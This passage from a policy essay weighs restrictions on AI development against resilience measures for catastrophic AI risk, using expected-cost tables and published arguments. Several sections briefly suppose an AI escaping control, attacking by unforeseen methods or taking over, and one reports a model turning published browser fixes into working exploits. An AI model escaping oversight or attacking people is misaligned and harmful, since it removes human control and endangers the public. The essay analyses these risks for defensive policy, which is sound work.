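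He thought the market was unlikely to correct this because AI companies don't bear the cost of harms spread across society. Suppose an AI system earns its maker $1 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society would be better off without the system. But if the company can lose at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is $200 million, and it will go ahead.

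Kolt proposed "algorithmic preparedness", based on five principles: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and a recalibration of risk. His description of the law is now partly out of date, since California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. His argument about incentives still applies, because a fine or a lawsuit cannot recover more than a company owns. It is a reason to give extreme harms more weight than companies do, but supporters of resilience could accept that and still prefer experimentation and a variety of defences to strict limits on AI.

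### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor object to an earlier step in the argument, estimating the probability of catastrophe. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds because the contents of the pack are known. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimates of AI catastrophe have neither kind of support and are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are also uncertain, and a restriction meant to prevent catastrophe might make one more likely.

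Carpenter and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by comparing AI with medicine. Regulators may not know how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and how much harm it does. With AI, people may not have thought of the harm at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments need some way to set priorities. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. But they point out that governments don't spend much on preparing for alien invasions, so being conceivable is not enough to make a danger a priority.

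Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Weitzman that nobody has enough data on the tail, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They think a probability estimate without a basis should not influence policy. Weitzman objected to treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero, and concluded that the less precisely we know the probability of an extreme disaster, the more seriously a cautious society should take that disaster. His conclusion depends on a mathematical assumption about disasters nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid that assumption, but a government that leaves a possible disaster out of its calculations makes the same choices as one that thinks the disaster is impossible.

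They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, across many possible futures. They also argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Working across many futures can mean two different things, as an invented example shows. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000. Resilience costs 1 and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 20 per cent, while a halt to AI development costs 20 and lowers it by 90 per cent. The table gives the total expected cost, including the cost of the measure.

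| Chance of catastrophe | Neither measure | Resilience alone | Halt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.8 | 20.1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 21 |
| 1% | 100 | 81 | 30 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 801 | 120 |

Resilience is never much worse than doing nothing, so it comes close to meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. But a government that wanted to avoid the most expensive mistake would choose the halt, because resilience costs 681 more than the halt at a 10 per cent risk, while the halt costs only 19 more than doing nothing at a 0.01 per cent risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute these figures, because they think restrictions could increase the risk and nobody can put a price on lost freedom. If the halt raised the chance of catastrophe, it would be the worst choice at every level of risk.

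Aryeh Englander, who reads their newsletter AI Snake Oil, replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it either. This weakens one of the main arguments against restrictions, though it doesn't show that they are right.

### Catastrophe as the standard

An essay in Breakthrough Journal disputes the usefulness of p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity or do comparable damage. Its two writers have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental disaster and claim no special knowledge of AI. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people expect, and the remedies are less sweeping.

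One essay proposes judging AI by whether it could cause a catastrophe, not by whether it could cause extinction. It criticizes, among other work, a 2025 RAND study that concluded AI could not cause extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads. A nuclear war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. The study did consider extinction through powerful greenhouse gases plausible, if AI could produce them secretly on a huge scale. The essay objects that an AI able to do that could presumably also make more warheads.

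An event that killed 800 million people would cause more expected deaths than extinction if it were more than ten times as likely, which is a good reason not to treat extinction as the only outcome that matters. That comparison leaves out the people who would never be born, and no evidence about AI can settle whether to count them.

The essay's standard also leaves much of the tail in place, because hundreds of millions of deaths would be among the most extreme outcomes in any harm distribution. The essay's emphasis on familiar routes to disaster supports familiar defences, such as protecting nuclear command systems and controlling pathogens, but a familiar type of danger can still be much larger than before, as COVID-19 was.

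### Anticipation and resilience

*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is the most direct challenge to the critics' division of labour. It contrasts resilience with anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Banning a hazardous drug is anticipation, while maintaining an industry that can develop drugs for new diseases is resilience. He thought anticipation worked for dangers that people could foresee well, and resilience for those they could not.

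Critics of resilience recommend almost the opposite, with resilience for frequent, foreseeable harms such as fraud and prevention for extreme harms that may take an unexpected form. Wildavsky would reply that nobody can design a safeguard against an unknown danger, but wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against almost anything, and prevention uses up some of those resources. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, he wanted every safety rule to save more people than it killed, since money spent on compliance can't buy better food or medical care.

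Wildavsky preferred trial and error to what he called trial without error, because people learn from mistakes. But they have to survive the mistakes first, as he had recognised ten years earlier. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". In his later book, Wildavsky also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

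How foreseeable a danger is and whether people could recover from it are separate questions. A virus engineered to spread before symptoms appear is foreseeable, because researchers have described it in detail, and society might not recover from it, so Wildavsky's general rule and his exception both favor anticipation. The two conflict when the danger is an attack by a superintelligence using a method nobody has thought of. The rule favors resilience because people cannot foresee the method, while the exception favors anticipation because they might not recover.

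MIRI's proposal to halt the development of superintelligence avoids part of the difficulty, because people don't need to foresee how a system would attack if they never build it. They only have to agree that building it is too dangerous, but they would have to agree before making the kind of error that Wildavsky expected them to learn from.

### The tail of prevention

Anyone who chooses a strategy based on extreme outcomes has to consider those that prevention could cause. If limits on AI require the increasingly draconian enforcement that Narayanan and Kapoor predict, an authority able to carry it out worldwide would have enormous power. Buterin prefers decentralised defence partly because he fears that sort of control. In the worst case, the authority could become a dictatorship that nobody could remove.

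The ruin argument also applies to a global authority over AI. Suppose such an authority had a 0.02 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent dictatorship. The chance would be about 0.4 per cent over 20 years, but 18 per cent over 1,000 years. If the authority lowered the risk of extinction from AI in the first 20 years from 5 to 1 per cent, most people would probably accept the risk of dictatorship for that period. They might not accept it for 1,000 years, especially if researchers had meanwhile learned to make AI safe.

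The duration of the controls therefore matters as much as their strictness. A halt with a fixed end date would limit the risk of permanent control, but developers could wait for it to expire. Buterin's soft pause would last only a year or two and spread the power among several bodies. Neither arrangement guarantees that governments would give up the power on schedule. Supporters of prevention have to estimate that risk with no better data than they have on AI catastrophe.

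## Whether resilience and prevention compete

A government that decides to spend heavily on catastrophic risk still has to divide the money between resilience and prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' chain helps here because it multiplies the probabilities that a catastrophe starts, becomes global and then kills everyone. With the same invented values as before, the risk of extinction is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1%.

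Suppose prevention halves the first factor and resilience halves the second. Whichever one the government funds first removes 0.05 percentage points of risk. The other then removes only 0.025 points, because the first has already halved the risk. The two are partial substitutes, so a programme worth its cost on its own may no longer be worth it once the other is in place.

Money should go first to whichever approach, prevention or resilience, can next halve the risk for less. In a hypothetical case with a budget of $16 billion, the first three halvings cost $4 billion, $8 billion and $16 billion through prevention, and $1 billion, $3 billion and $9 billion through resilience.

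| Plan | Halvings it can afford | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention only | 2 | 0.025% |
| Resilience only | 3 | 0.0125% |
| Cheapest available halving each time | 4 | 0.00625% |

The best plan buys resilience first but spends three-quarters of the money on prevention.

Critics of resilience can accept this arithmetic but dispute how much it would cost to halve each factor. They would say that no amount of money could halve the second or third factor for a hostile superintelligence, so all funding should go to prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor might say that no amount of money could permanently keep dangerous capabilities in few hands. The actual costs are mostly unknown. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan would at least halve the worst biological risks, but that is the team's judgement of its own plan.

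In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) accepts that prevention comes out ahead in expected-value calculations for existential risk, but doubts that extra effort would achieve the most if it went to prevention. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on testing models and limiting their use, and contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if those steps failed. If prevention stopped 99 per cent of attempts to cause a disaster, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeded.

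### The time that restrictions buy

Restrictions can also make resilience more valuable by allowing time to build defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to models anyone can use. During that period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

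Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Like Bernardi and colleagues, she expects an indefinite ban to fail because dangerous models keep getting cheaper to build. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

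Suppose a defence takes 12 months to build and a dangerous capability reaches the public four months after a leading company develops it. If work on the defence starts when the capability first appears, society is exposed for eight months. Delaying the capability's spread by another four months would cut that to four. Forecasting the capability four months ahead and starting work then would have the same effect, which is why Toner favours trials that measure how much AI helps novices with biological weapons. But if nobody builds the defence, a delay only postpones the exposure.

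The buffer is short at present. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap differs between skills, and was six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings. At the pace Ng and colleagues estimated for emergency air filters, four months would be enough to protect about a third of critical workplaces in developed regions and 7 per cent of those worldwide.

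Some defences have to work much faster than that. Epoch AI also found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. In such a case, attackers can locate the flaw from the published fix, and a lag of several months between models does not help if users receive the update too late.

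Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He would use the time mainly for alignment, though society could build defences in the same period.

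Specific restrictions might deliver much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in their research on the next one. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, estimated how much delay this and two smaller steps by Anthropic would cause. The table shows the median estimates from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

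| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2 to 3 days (for dangerous capabilities in general) | |

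These figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland stresses they are highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, a waiting period would give defenders a few months, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks reducing the risk that far would probably require an international agreement.

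### How preparation can help restriction

Resilience can make a restriction easier to impose, as when stores of food and medicine make an infrastructure shutdown bearable. It can also help governments and companies coordinate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a climate disaster. When they did not know how much damage would trigger the disaster, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted everyone to cooperate. Companies that are unsure which AI capability is too dangerous, and how their rivals would react to it, have a similar reason not to cooperate.

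Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for specified emergencies. Suppose a cloud provider planned to close a data centre if an AI escaped, while a hospital planned to move its records there. The registry could reveal the conflict before an emergency. It might also make companies more willing to restrict themselves, because each could see what the others had promised. No government has tried this for AI, and companies may prefer to keep their plans vague so that they can change them under competitive pressure.

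### Money and attention

There is little direct evidence that spending on resilience takes money from prevention. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation, measures that help people live with a changed climate, but nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for AI. They also observe that work on advanced AI mostly concerns the AI's capabilities, while work on more modest systems is often about adaptation. Mengesha and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also describe a field that concentrates on prevention. All three argue for more resilience, so they have a reason to emphasise its neglect, but nothing in their accounts suggests that it has crowded out prevention.

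Resilience and prevention also depend on different resources. Respirators and backup power would come largely from health and energy budgets, whereas limits on AI need legislation, inspectors and diplomacy. They are more likely to compete for politicians' attention. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions have the advantage in the United States because a president can act alone against a few companies, while resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. On this account, restrictions would be more likely to crowd out resilience than the reverse.

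Some decisions force a choice between resilience and prevention. Releasing a powerful open-weight model gives defenders a tool they can run on their own machines, but it also ends the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare before the model's capabilities become widely available. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American policy group, argues that too much emphasis on nonproliferation could weaken American national security. It favours making AI systems harder to misuse and building them into defences.

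### Whether preparation makes people complacent

Critics also fear that visible preparations will reassure voters and weaken support for restrictions. Economists call this kind of effect moral hazard. In an example from *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, a shop owner with good theft insurance may take less care to secure the premises.

Climate policy offers the closest test, since adaptation corresponds to resilience and cutting emissions to prevention. Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, describe two conflicting predictions. Talk of adaptation might reduce support for cutting emissions by making climate change seem manageable, or increase it by making people aware of how expensive adaptation will be.

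*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments that found no evidence that discussing adaptation reduced support for cutting emissions or concern about the climate. Political moderates who read about adaptation gave climate change a higher priority in the first experiment, but not in the second. Surveys in Britain and Switzerland, reported in *Hand in Hand*, found that people who support adaptation also tend to support cutting emissions, but worry about the climate could explain both.

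The evidence is mixed. *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, which reports experiments with 1,500 Chinese university students, starts from the view that attention to adaptation, especially new green technology, lowers people's intentions to limit warming. In a separate study, messages about geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate or removing carbon dioxide from the air) made little or no difference to the way about 340,000 Facebook users responded to an environmental charity. In an earlier experiment, however, learning about carbon dioxide removal reduced support for policies to cut emissions.

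Most of these studies measure what individuals say or do after reading a short text. But governments and companies make the decisions that matter most for AI, and *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application* warns that institutions may respond to incentives that surveys miss. A minister under pressure from industry might cite a new pandemic stockpile to argue for lighter rules even if voters felt no safer.

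Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI. Researchers could easily tell one group about preparations for an engineered pandemic, then ask everyone whether they support limits on AI models. The climate results suggest that the effect on public opinion would be small. Those results have little bearing on Gandhi and colleagues' suggestion that companies might adjust their safeguards to a country's defences, which would openly trade prevention for resilience.

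Insurers limit moral hazard partly by making customers pay the first part of any loss. A government could similarly make developers pay part of the cost of any failure, and could refuse to relax a restriction until tests showed that the relevant defence worked.

### Who pays

Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". Hospitals, power companies and taxpayers pay instead, which gives developers a reason to prefer resilience to restrictions. Simons and colleagues note that technology companies have used the word "resilience" when promoting their charitable projects and opposing regulation. They also raise the objection that this passes responsibility to people who must then adjust to whatever the companies build. They do not show that such messages have changed any law.

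Amodei's call for a slowdown suggests that at least one developer wants more than resilience. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also says that new AI laws should leave companies' existing liability for harm in place. Liability makes developers bear some of the cost of weak defences.

The benefits of resilience spread across society while the costs fall on whoever builds it, so Mengesha expects companies to provide too little. A tax on AI companies could fund the defences and reduce the companies' incentive to favour resilience over prevention because others pay for it. But it would also give the government a financial interest in the industry's growth.

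### What would change the best mix

The less time there is before dangerous systems arrive, the more restrictions matter. Defences that take five years to build will not be ready for a danger two years away unless restrictions delay it by three years. Stockpiled masks and DNA screening could be ready sooner. With twenty years to prepare, a country could install air filters during ordinary renovations, at much lower cost.

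How fast capabilities spread matters most for misuse. If public models catch up in four months, restricting the leading models can delay terrorists only by about that long, and most of the extra effort should go into defences. Loss of control is different because the first dangerous system would probably appear inside one of the few companies able to train the most advanced models. Governments could restrict those companies no matter how quickly cheaper copies followed. Toner supports some restrictions of this kind and is less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover. Who has the capability may therefore be a better guide to the balance between prevention and resilience than how severe the harm would be. An engineered pandemic could kill billions, but if many people had the means to make one, society would have to rely heavily on defences.

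How heavy the tail is affects which defences are worth buying. If the tail exponent is α, halving the damage in every disaster lowers the chance of an extreme one by as much as α halvings of the number of disasters. At equal cost, reducing the damage is better when α is above 1, and reducing the number is better when it is below 1. Corral's exponent for epidemics is 0.344, so if halving the number of epidemics cost $10 billion, halving the deaths in each would be the better purchase only if it cost less than about $3.4 billion. DNA screening and clean air can also make large epidemics rarer, so this does not always favour prevention over resilience.
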